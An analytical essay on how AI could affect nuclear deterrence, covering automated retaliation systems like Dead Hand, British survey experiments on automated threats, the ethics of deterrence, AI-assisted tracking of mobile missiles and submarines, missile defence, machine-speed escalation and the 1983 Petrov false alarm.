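In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own Dead Hand, based on AI. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president too little time to respond to an attack. Their system would detect the attack and direct American forces according to decisions made in advance. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated the proposal.

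Part of the American system is already automatic. Horowitz points out that once a person activates an emergency launch message, the system delivers it to commanders in the field without further human help. Lowther and McGiffin would go further and automate the response to a warning of attack. The Soviet Perimeter system looked for nuclear explosions that had already happened, but a system that had to respond before the missiles landed would rely on radar and satellites, which have produced false alarms.

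Few other specialists want to remove people from the decision. Horowitz thinks most leaders would dislike giving up control in a crisis, and that armed forces do not want weapons they can't trust. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that nuclear use will always depend on decisions by political leaders. The United States, Britain, France and China have promised to keep humans in control, but Russia has not.

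Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation is most attractive to states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. A dictator who fears that his officers would disobey a launch order or turn against him may also prefer a system that needs fewer of them. The governments most likely to build a Dead Hand may therefore be those with small arsenals and isolated leaders, and they are unlikely to test it as thoroughly as a richer, more open country would.

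### A Cuban blockade by autonomous ships

The machine does not have to control nuclear weapons. The Lowy Institute recounts a thought experiment in which Horowitz imagines the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with autonomous ships. President Kennedy had ordered a naval blockade to stop Soviet ships from bringing more weapons to Cuba. In Horowitz's version, software on the American ships automatically fires at any Soviet ship that breaks the blockade. If the Soviet government knew this, it would realize that only its own captains could prevent a battle.

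This threat is easier to believe than one to destroy Moscow, because sinking a freighter would not in itself cause America's destruction. As Schelling described, it works because the first shots might lead to something worse. But Horowitz thinks it would be hard to persuade the Soviet government that the software is really in control. An autonomous warship looks much like one whose captain is waiting for orders, and the Americans would have good reason to claim their ships were autonomous even if they were not.

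The real blockade also depended on flexibility. On 25 October 1962 the US Navy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* pass without boarding it, partly because Kennedy wanted to give Khrushchev more time. Programmers could have written an exception for tankers, but only if somebody had thought of it before the crisis. Automatic fire could at most have stopped new deliveries. Kennedy had to bargain to get the missiles already in Cuba removed, and he offered not to invade the island and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

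Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits human restraint with helping to avert catastrophe in 1962, but also notes that almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes. A machine built to follow their advice would probably have attacked. Kennedy could reject that advice because the decision was still his to make, and an automatic threat is designed to remove that choice.

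### The Estonia experiments

No government has publicly used an automated nuclear system to threaten another in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such threats with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still led Russia, and Russian troops had invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend.

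The experiments used three versions of a Russian threat:

- **Ambiguous:** Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and did not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit:** Putin said that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack.
- **Automated:** Putin made the same explicit threat and announced that AI would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

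In the explicit and automated versions, participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. All of them responded to the ambiguous threat, then about half to the explicit threat and half to the automated one. A sentence in the text said that Putin would make the final decision under the explicit threat and that a computer would under the automated one. The second study, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and left out that sentence, which made the two threats sound more alike. The third study, in October 2024, used the second study's wording with 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who each responded to all three threats.

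Being explicit made a clear difference. In the first study, 35 percent of participants thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the ambiguous threat, and 56 percent thought so after one of the two explicit nuclear threats. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 percent. The effects of automation, over and above an explicit threat, were less consistent:

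| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Russia | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to defy Russia | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

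In the first study, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the explicit threat. But over 40 percent supported defying Russia even when the threat was automated.

The MPs are the most interesting group because they are closer to the people who would decide. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent after the ambiguous threat and at about 39 percent after each of the other two. They found the automated threat no more credible, yet fewer of them were willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their own estimates when nobody could reason with the computer, or may have thought the public would more readily forgive them for backing down to a machine.

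Both explanations are plausible, but the result may also be partly chance. A difference of 9 points among 117 MPs is about ten people. The researchers compared the two threats on three questions. If automation had no effect on any of them, and the questions were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 6 percent.

The 2026 journal version reports the same main findings as the 2025 preprint, but it moves the ambiguous threat to an appendix, focuses on comparing the automated and explicit threats, and calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In their August 2026 article for general readers, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote more simply that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down", though only the first of the three studies found both effects.

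Some effects of the threats would hurt Russia later. The explicit threats, automated or not, made the public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons than the ambiguous threat did. Automation did not add significantly to this reaction. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may be partly because attitudes were already close to their limits. A Russian leader who cared mainly about the next few weeks might accept these effects, because new British weapons would take years to arrive.

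### Would an opponent believe that the machine is on?

The participants were told that two intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine existed. A real government would have to judge that for itself, and Putin could announce a machine he had never built.

Doubt weakens the threat less than one might expect, though, because nuclear war is so costly. Suppose the opponent thinks there is a chance s that the machine is on. If it is on, retaliation is 95 percent likely, and if it is off, 1 percent likely. The overall chance of retaliation is then

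p = 0.95s + 0.01(1 − s)

With C at 300 and G at 10, an attacker is deterred once p exceeds one in thirty, which happens when s is only about 2.5 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz make the same point without numbers, arguing that a claim to have switched on such a system only has to seem possible. An opponent that thinks the owner would switch the machine off in time would need to be more convinced that it is on to be deterred, but attacking would still be a large gamble.

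A government might be tempted to bluff about automation, since even an unproven claim could frighten an opponent. But its opponent can make the same claim. If both sides really did hand their decisions to machines, neither could back down in a crisis. They would be like two drivers in a game of chicken who had both thrown away their steering wheels, each hoping to make the other swerve.

### The same device in an aggressor's hands

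Putin's imagined system in the Estonia scenario could use much the same technology as Dead Hand but would fire under different conditions. Dead Hand was meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, whereas Putin's system would protect an invasion by punishing NATO for helping an ally.

Automated threats pose a serious difficulty for Nobel's argument. They may satisfy premise 3 by being believable, but peace also depends on who makes them. If NATO announced first that a machine would answer any invasion of Estonia, Russia might be deterred from invading. But if Russia seized the country and then announced that its own machine would answer any attempt to retake it, NATO might be deterred from trying. The advantage goes to whoever commits first, and an aggressor usually chooses when a crisis begins.

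The experiments covered only the aggressor's use of automated threats and did not test whether a defender's automated threat would have stopped the invasion. They are therefore better evidence that automation could help protect a conquest than that it could prevent a conquest.

### Assurance from a machine that can misfire

A machine that might fire by mistake weakens assurance, the promise that the opponent will be safe if it complies. RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false reading by Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war between Russia and the United States.

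In the extended inequality, (p − q)C > G, q is the chance that the opponent suffers the harm even if it complies. A machine raises p, because it will almost certainly fire when provoked, but it may also raise q. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.05, the expected loss from defying the threat is 270 more than the expected loss from complying, so the threat deters easily. But complying carries an expected loss of 15, which is more than the prize of 10 that the opponent has given up. This gives the opponent a reason to try to disable the machine, perhaps by attacking it.

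The experiments contain a hint that people notice both effects. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO defied Russia, and by slightly more if NATO held back. The difference between defying and complying therefore hardly changed. The MPs' average estimates show the same pattern:

| MPs' estimated chance of nuclear use | If NATO defies the threat | By mistake, if it does not | Difference |
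|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | 38.5% | 26.3% | 12.2 points |
| Automated threat | 39.1% | 28.2% | 10.9 points |

According to the inequality, automation should not have made anyone more willing to back down. Participants may have understood the two questions differently, so the subtraction gives only a rough estimate. Still, it suggests that some of them backed down because the machine frightened them in general, rather than because complying would make them much safer.

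Schwartz and Horowitz think that a greater fear of accidents could help the side making the threat, because brinkmanship works by raising the risk of war. But the fear helps only if the opponent can lower the risk by giving in. A climber who moves towards the edge has power over the companion roped to him because he will move back if the companion agrees. Agreeing would not help if the danger came from a fraying rope.

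### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Even a threat that works perfectly raises a moral problem. To deter an attack, a government may have to threaten to kill millions of civilians who had no part in it, and most people think killing them would be wrong. In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka asked whether preventing the attack can justify intending to kill them.

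Kavka described a situation in which a defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack or less. But if the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose the rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking if it expects no retaliation, and a 1 percent chance if it expects retaliation. If the attack and the retaliation would each cause one unit of deaths, the expected harm is 0.1 without the intention to retaliate and 0.01 × 2, or 0.02, with it. The intention reduces expected deaths, even though carrying it out could only add to them.

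Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions:

- It can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to perform.
- A rational and good person cannot form this intention, because such a person knows that he would have no good reason to carry it out.
- It may therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself, so that he becomes someone who would retaliate.

Kavka rejected the common principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. But he thought it usually holds, because intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention is unusual because it is useful in itself, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens.

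Those who accept the principle reply that good effects don't excuse holding innocent people hostage. The theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend without a single death on the roads because every driver had a baby tied to the front bumper. No baby was hurt and many lives were saved, but tying them there was still wrong. Defenders of deterrence can answer that the babies are treated much worse than the citizens of a nuclear-armed rival, who go about their lives freely and may not even think about the threat. That makes the wrong smaller, but it doesn't justify using the citizens' lives as a bargaining tool.

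### MacIntosh's case for letting machines retaliate

Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher who has written on Kavka's problem, defends delegating retaliation to machines. His "Fire and Forget" (2021) argues that autonomous weapons can be morally preferable, and sometimes morally required, including for deterrence. A good leader may be unable to intend a terrible retaliation, or may lose the will to order it. The same leader can switch on a machine that will retaliate, without first becoming a worse person. The War on the Rocks article on machine-made threats describes the advantage similarly. Because nobody has to stay resolute, the opponent has no reason to hope that someone's conscience will prevent retaliation.

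Handing retaliation over to a machine avoids Kavka's second and third paradoxes, but not the moral objection to retaliation itself. Whoever switches on the machine knowingly arranges for innocent people to die under certain conditions. A leader who merely intends to retaliate can still change his mind when the missiles arrive, and by Kavka's account he ought to. The machine removes this last chance to spare the other country's people. A defender of MacIntosh can reply that the chance of mercy makes an attack more likely, so keeping it could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

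Which of them is right by that measure depends partly on how often the machine makes mistakes. Suppose that a human leader would retaliate only half the time, and that the rival, knowing this, attacks with a chance of 3 percent. The expected harm is 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.045. Against a machine that always retaliates, the rival attacks with a chance of 1 percent, so the expected harm is 0.02. But the machine might also launch by mistake with probability f, and the other side would retaliate, adding 2f. The machine saves lives only if

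0.02 + 2f < 0.045

which means that f must be below 1.25 percent. Nobody can measure such a small risk in a system that has never fought a nuclear war, and testing it on simulated attacks would show only how it handles the attacks that its designers had imagined.

MacIntosh's argument also depends on Kavka's condition that the threat be needed to prevent a grave injustice. Putin's imagined machine fails this condition because it protects an invasion. An American machine that answered nuclear attacks on American cities would be meant to prevent a grave injustice, but it might not be needed. Even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter such an attack, and few leaders would count on a country not to retaliate after its cities had been destroyed.

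Automation would make the biggest difference to the credibility of threats that are hard to believe, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a small ally or a piece of captured territory. People doubt these threats mainly because carrying them out would be disastrous for everyone, including the country that made them. The prospect of that disaster is also the best moral reason to leave a person free not to carry them out.

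## AI and the survival of nuclear retaliation

Even a machine that always retaliates when attacked needs missiles left to fire. Premise 4 of Nobel's argument is that neither side can escape the harm of war by striking first. Between nuclear powers, this holds as long as enough weapons would survive a surprise attack. AI might help an attacker find hidden missiles, cut off the commanders who control them and shoot down the few that are launched.

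Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, think the most important question about AI and global security is whether AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In an interview recorded in November 2025 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, they argued that a lead in AI could let one great power dominate another only if the weaker one lost that ability.

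### How weapons survive an attack

Concrete protects missiles in silos, but silos cannot move, so an attacker with enough accurate warheads can aim at all of them. Other forces survive because the attacker does not know where to aim. Missile submarines hide in the ocean, and trucks carrying mobile missiles can scatter along roads and into shelters. Governments also bury their command posts or keep them moving, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch.

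Mobile launchers and missile submarines are easier to find in peacetime. An analyst writing as pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison, and that most nuclear powers have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. An attack without warning would catch much of an arsenal at known locations. Once a crisis begins, the launchers scatter and the attacker has to track them. AI might make the biggest difference in that tracking.

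### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 300 launchers, each with one warhead, and a surprise attack destroys each launcher with probability 0.9. On average, 30 survive. If the probability rises to 0.99, an average of 3 survive, and the chance that none survive is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

This assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. In a real attack, many launchers could survive or fail for the same reason. The attacker's software might misread a new kind of camouflage everywhere at once, or a cyberattack might stop the launch order from reaching any of the survivors. The last two rows of the table give each of these shared failures a 10 percent chance.

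| Attack | Average number able to retaliate | Chance that none can |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys each launcher with probability 0.9 | 30 | Practically zero |
| Destroys each launcher with probability 0.99 | 3 | 5% |
| As in the second row, but tracking may fail and leave half the launchers intact | 18 | 4% |
| As in the first row, but a cyberattack may block every launch order | 27 | 10% |

In the third row, an attacker who expected to face about three missiles has a one in ten chance of facing 150. In the fourth row, the defender still has 27 usable launchers on average, but the chance that it cannot retaliate rises from almost zero to 10 percent. Averages can therefore mislead both sides. An attacker has to worry about a mistake that affects its whole plan, while a defender has to worry about a weakness that all its weapons share.

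### Tracking missiles on the move

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks AI is already making mobile forces much easier to find. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) describes how an army could follow a missile launcher by combining data from hacked phones, computer intrusions, satellite images and drone video. He compares this to the phone apps that American car insurers offer in return for a discount. The apps record where customers go, how hard they accelerate and how many left turns they make, and the insurer can tell from the pattern whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken expects such tracking to make international security more dangerous, perhaps unacceptably so, over the next 15 years.

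The comparison has a weakness because the insurer's customers install the app themselves and have no reason to hide, while missile crews can leave their phones behind to avoid being tracked.

Bracken is right, however, that combining sources is what matters. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that in a country with a million vehicles per launcher, software that mistook just 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. If the country had 300 launchers, the attacker would have 30,000 false targets to sort through. A second source with the same error rate would reduce them to three, provided its mistakes were independent of the first's.

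A clever defender will make sure that an attacker's failures to find missile launchers are not independent. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. No satellite photograph, however sharp, could have shown the difference between it and the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads.

The sensors have limits too. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that satellite cameras can see the ground only about 30 percent of the time, because of darkness and cloud. Radar works at night and through cloud, but *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT thesis, found that tracking mobile launchers by radar would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap countermeasures could defeat the system.

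Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to satellite surveillance. The Finnish company ICEYE has built radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. They cover far less ground than the large military satellites that planners once had in mind, but Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. Countermeasures are a more lasting problem for an attacker than cost.

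Recognition software can fail badly in new conditions. In a test from 2021 or earlier, the US Air Force trained an experimental program to spot a missile from an oblique angle, then gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, but a rival can save its best tricks for a war, so even excellent software would first encounter some of them during the attack.

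There is thus much better evidence that mobile launchers can occasionally be detected than that nearly all of them can be tracked at once, which a disarming strike requires. Li Bin of Tsinghua University examined an earlier American plan for radar satellites in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* and found that simple countermeasures could probably interrupt the tracking, but that the size of the American arsenal still left the Chinese missiles' survival in doubt.

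### Finding submarines

The ocean is harder to search than the land because radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while within range of targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a future magnetic sensor that could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, much further than current ones can. Scanning the whole patrol area once a day with such sensors would take about 10,000 aircraft drones flying continuously, or 100,000 underwater drones. Watching the whole area continuously would take millions of floating sensors.

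AI could improve the search without changing this geometry. The most recent technical assessment, Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only using AI to analyse passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, improved detection. Sanchez calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Climate change may help submarines to hide, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of underwater listening in most areas.

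Other researchers disagree. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study, that the task of hiding missile submarines from future sensors may prove "insuperable". Asia Times reports a forecast that the oceans could become transparent by the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that a network of sensors and AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Two British analysts quoted in the same report reply that such a network would need many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the sounds of particular submarines.

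Even at the 5 percent figure, an attacker would face a serious risk of retaliation. If ten submarines were at sea and each had an independent 5 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 40 percent. A single American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads.

Submarines are easier to find when they have to leave port through narrow waters, because the enemy has a much smaller area to watch. Fetter and Sankaran think better magnetic sensors could be useful in places such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission in March that the United States and its allies have long had the advantage in undersea warfare. American planners therefore have less to fear from this technology than Chinese planners do, and a study of the open ocean may not reassure the Chinese much.

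### Cutting off the commanders

A cyberattack on nuclear command would be the most efficient way to disarm a country, because it could disable submarines, missiles and bombers at once. Nuclear command systems do have weaknesses. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door that could have let outsiders send launch orders to American missile submarines.

Experience in war is less encouraging for an attacker. Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled the modems of a satellite network, hoping to disrupt Ukrainian command, but Ukrainian forces still defended themselves effectively. Fetter and Sankaran count more than 100 later attacks on satellite systems in that war, none of them as sophisticated. They suggest that the best cyberattacks may work only once, when nobody expects them. An attacker also cannot test a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command in peacetime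 without risking discovery.

They conclude that cyber weapons are unlikely to tempt a government into a nuclear attack, though a government that had already decided to attack might use them to improve its chances. AI has since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which weakens the first half of that conclusion. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair the flaws, but nuclear command systems include old equipment that takes a long time to change.

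### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence multiplies the effect of a first strike. If an attack destroys each of the 300 launchers with probability 0.9 and a defence then stops nine in ten of the surviving missiles, about three get through, as many as after a 99 percent effective attack without a defence. The chance that none get through is 5 percent, but it rises to 74 percent if the attack destroys each launcher with probability 0.99 and the defence stays the same. A defence that would fail against a full attack could therefore be valuable to a government that strikes first, so rivals may see it as a threat.

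Existing defences fall far short of this. According to pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of stopping its target. If the United States spread them as evenly as possible across 30 incoming missiles, about ten would get through, even without decoys.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, which is to include satellites that ram missiles while their engines are still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, modelled what this would take. The distance an interceptor can cover is roughly

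speed × (burn time − release time)

where release time is how long the system needs to detect the launch, judge it and send an interceptor. Automation can reduce the release time. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, an interceptor moving at 4 kilometres a second can cover 220 kilometres if release takes 45 seconds, and 340 if it takes 15. The longer reach covers about 2.4 times the area, so the defender needs fewer than half as many satellites. But at 15 seconds a person has practically no time to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

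Stein and colleagues estimate that, even with quick decisions, guarding against a handful of North Korean missiles could take more than 5,000 interceptors. Guarding against missiles from China's silos would take several thousand under the most optimistic assumptions and tens of thousands under less optimistic ones, with only one shot at each missile. About a fifth of the satellites would need replacing every year.

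Russia and China could respond by building more missiles, shortening the time the missiles' engines burn or attacking the satellites. They could also use up the interceptors by launching cheap rockets that look like missiles, a trick that works best against a highly automated system. Pimpale forecasts that AI could make about 100,000 space-based interceptors affordable, but no country has shown it can build a defence close to that scale.

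### Why a mistaken belief is dangerous

A country does not have to be able to disarm its rival for premise 4 to fail. Suppose government A thinks there is a chance q that its rival B is about to fire all 300 of its missiles. If A waits, it expects 300q of them to arrive. If A attacks first, it expects only the survivors, S. Attacking first promises fewer hits when

q > S/300

If A expects 30 of B's missiles to survive a first strike, striking first looks better only if A puts the chance of B attacking above 10 percent. If A expects 3 to survive, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The calculation exaggerates the temptation, because the first few warheads would do a disproportionate share of the damage and because A can also deter B by threatening to retaliate. But the number of surviving missiles is only A's estimate. If overconfident software put it at 3 when the true number was 30, A would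 be as tempted to attack as if the estimate were correct.

B's beliefs matter too. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers worried American AI could help locate and strike China's missiles. This worry can influence what China builds and how it behaves in a crisis, though it does not prove that the United States has this ability. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI has changed the balance of power.

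Ordinary fighting could then look like the start of a disarming strike. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of a war over Taiwan in which American forces attack Chinese regional missiles, some of which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Scattering the launchers for safety is also risky, because an enemy who sees the preparations may attack before the launchers leave their bases.

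A government that doubts its missiles would survive has two obvious responses. One is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. If it works, all 300 missiles launch before they can be destroyed, and the attacker gains nothing by going first. But leaders have only a few minutes to decide, so a false alarm could start the war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that as first strikes become more feasible, nuclear powers will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Launch on warning might also be too slow. pimpale estimates that missiles from a submarine near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

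The other response is a larger arsenal. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicted arms races because more missiles can make up for better tracking. Relying on numbers alone is expensive, though. If an attack destroyed 99 percent of launchers, a country would need 3,000 of them to keep 30. If decoys reduced that share to 90 percent, 30 of the original 300 would survive. China has nevertheless been building silos in large numbers, with 320 in its three large silo fields by the counts that Stein and colleagues give.

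### What AI offers the defender

AI can also help hide and protect nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran suggest using it to generate false radio traffic that would be hard to distinguish from real traffic. A defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each genuine one. Large groups of small satellites could take over communications and attack warning from the few big satellites used now, so that an enemy could no longer disable these functions by destroying a handful of satellites.

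Better warning would reduce the pressure to fire early. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information before it reaches a leader. A leader who trusts the system to detect a real attack can wait when the signs are unclear. This benefit depends on the software working reliably in a situation that has never occurred.

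The defender's biggest advantage is that it needs only a few warheads to survive. Even if an attack destroyed each of the 300 launchers with probability 0.999, at least one warhead would have a 26 percent chance of surviving, and on average 0.3 would survive. If losing a city counts as 100 and the prize is worth 10, the attacker's expected loss is 0.3 × 100, or 30, three times what it hopes to gain. That should be enough to deter an attack in a dispute over an island. The calculation is less reassuring when a government believes that its rival is about to attack anyway, because it is then choosing between losing one city and losing many.

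### When research moves faster than submarines

Assessments such as Sanchez's cover technologies that scientists already understand. Generous and colleagues, at Los Alamos, worry more about what AI might discover. Defence planners have assumed that science advances slowly enough for weapons to keep up. Construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

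Generous and colleagues think that the search for new ways to detect submarines could suddenly speed up, and their best evidence comes from biology. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, researchers would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached within a few years.

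Protein research was unusually well suited to AI because AlphaFold could learn from a large public collection of known structures. Navies keep the sounds of their submarines secret. A promising detection method would also need trials at sea before a country risked its survival on it, and the attacker would then have to manufacture and deploy the sensors. pimpale, who is much more optimistic about AI, accepts that experiments will limit the speed of research, but still estimates that a country with a large enough lead could develop a usable first-strike capability in two to five years.

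That forecast assumes that AI will be able to automate much software and design work by the mid-2030s. This could happen sooner, since AI agents already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Building thousands of satellites and interceptors will be harder to speed up, and a rival would probably notice the buildup.

Two to five years is still much less than the eleven it takes to build a submarine, but the defender doesn't have to wait for a new one. It can send more of its existing submarines to sea, change their routes, dig tunnels for its launchers and deploy decoys. Some of these measures would take only months, but none would help unless the defender knew, or guessed correctly, what the attacker had discovered.

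Generous and colleagues therefore recommend preparing many different means of retaliation, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. This would protect a country against the kind of shared failure that makes the case in the fourth row of the table so dangerous. But a rival would see a growing collection of new strategic weapons and could not be sure they were meant only for retaliation. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy could lead to a destabilizing arms race.

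## Machine speed, accidents and AI advice in a crisis

Launch on warning can save a country's missiles from a first strike, but only if its leaders decide within minutes whether an alarm is real. AI could give them less time or more. Both matter for premise 5 of Nobel's argument, that the weapons act only as leaders intend. The premise fails if machines on both sides begin a war before any leader knows. It also fails, in a weaker sense, if leaders choose war because software gave them false information or bad advice.

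### How a small mistake could grow

Imagine American and Chinese drones patrolling the same stretch of sea, each programmed to defend itself automatically.

1. A sensor on an American drone mistakes a sharp turn by a Chinese drone for the start of an attack.
2. The American drone fires.
3. Software on a nearby Chinese ship detects the shot and fires back, at the drone and at the ship that launched it.
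4. The American ship's defences automatically fire at the Chinese ship.
5. Officers on both sides learn of the fight when it is already between ships, and each side believes that the other attacked first.

Only the first step is an error. After that, every machine works as its programmers intended, yet together they start a battle that nobody ordered.

How far such an exchange goes depends on how strong each reply is and how many replies come before somebody intervenes. Suppose each reply takes 10 seconds and is 20 percent stronger than the last, and leaders need five minutes to understand the situation and stop it. That leaves time for 30 replies, and the last would be 1.2^30, or about 240, times as strong as the first shot. Real ships would run out of ammunition long before then. If each reply were instead 20 percent weaker than the last, the thirtieth would be about a thousandth as strong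 as the first shot, so the fight would die out by itself. Speed is therefore most dangerous when the rules call for each reply to be stronger than the last. If people took five minutes over each reply, leaders could stop even a growing exchange after about one reply.

Stock markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down steeply within minutes. A five-second automatic pause at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped end the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses the same day. Rival armed forces have no exchange above them to impose a pause. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial from a group that campaigns for arms control, suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automatic "firebreaks" in their command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards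 nuclear war. A country could install a pause without its rival's agreement, but it might lose ships while its own weapons were paused.

Automation can be dangerous even if it never fires a weapon. In a fictional scenario published by the American National Defense University (NDU Press, 2018), China connects a decision-support program directly to its logistics, cyber and space systems, so that the program can raise their readiness by itself. A Vietnamese fishing boat then collides with a Chinese vessel and sinks it, along with the secret weapons equipment on board. Ten minutes later an American carrier group happens to enter the area. Within two hours the scenario ends in a nuclear exchange. The story is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but it illustrates a risk that designers could easily overlook, because steps that seem like sensible precautions to one side can look like preparations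 for an attack to the other.

RAND researchers who studied deterrence for the US Air Force concluded that a single technology typically enables a failure of deterrence but is not its main cause. Two governments that want to avoid war, for example, will probably find a way to explain a lost drone. The researchers thought the risk was greatest when several technologies together worsen the older causes of war, such as fear of a surprise attack.

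### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person slowing down a crisis took place in a bunker near Moscow. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and later four more. The officer on duty was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

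Petrov judged that the alarm was false. He later explained that his training had taught him to expect a massive American first strike, so an attack with five missiles made no sense. He did not fully trust the satellites, which were new, and the ground radars had detected nothing after several minutes.

According to Podvig's (1994) history of the satellites, the designers wanted every warning to come from both satellites and radars, which worked on different physical principles, because the same disturbance was unlikely to fool both. But the Soviet Union never finished its radar network, so it depended more on the satellites than the designers had intended.

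The satellites had detected sunlight. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, that angle could line up the satellite with the sun and the clouds so that the clouds reflected far more sunlight into the sensor. Afterwards the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit as a check.

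The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be overstated, because his job was to report to his superiors, not to launch missiles, and they might have doubted the alarm too. Accounts differ on whether he told them about the alarm at the time. The case is still good evidence that warning systems can fail in ways their designers did not foresee. A program could have applied Petrov's rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but it would not have reproduced his general distrust of a new system unless somebody had thought to program that in. An engineer who knew that reflections could trigger false alarms would have corrected that fault instead.

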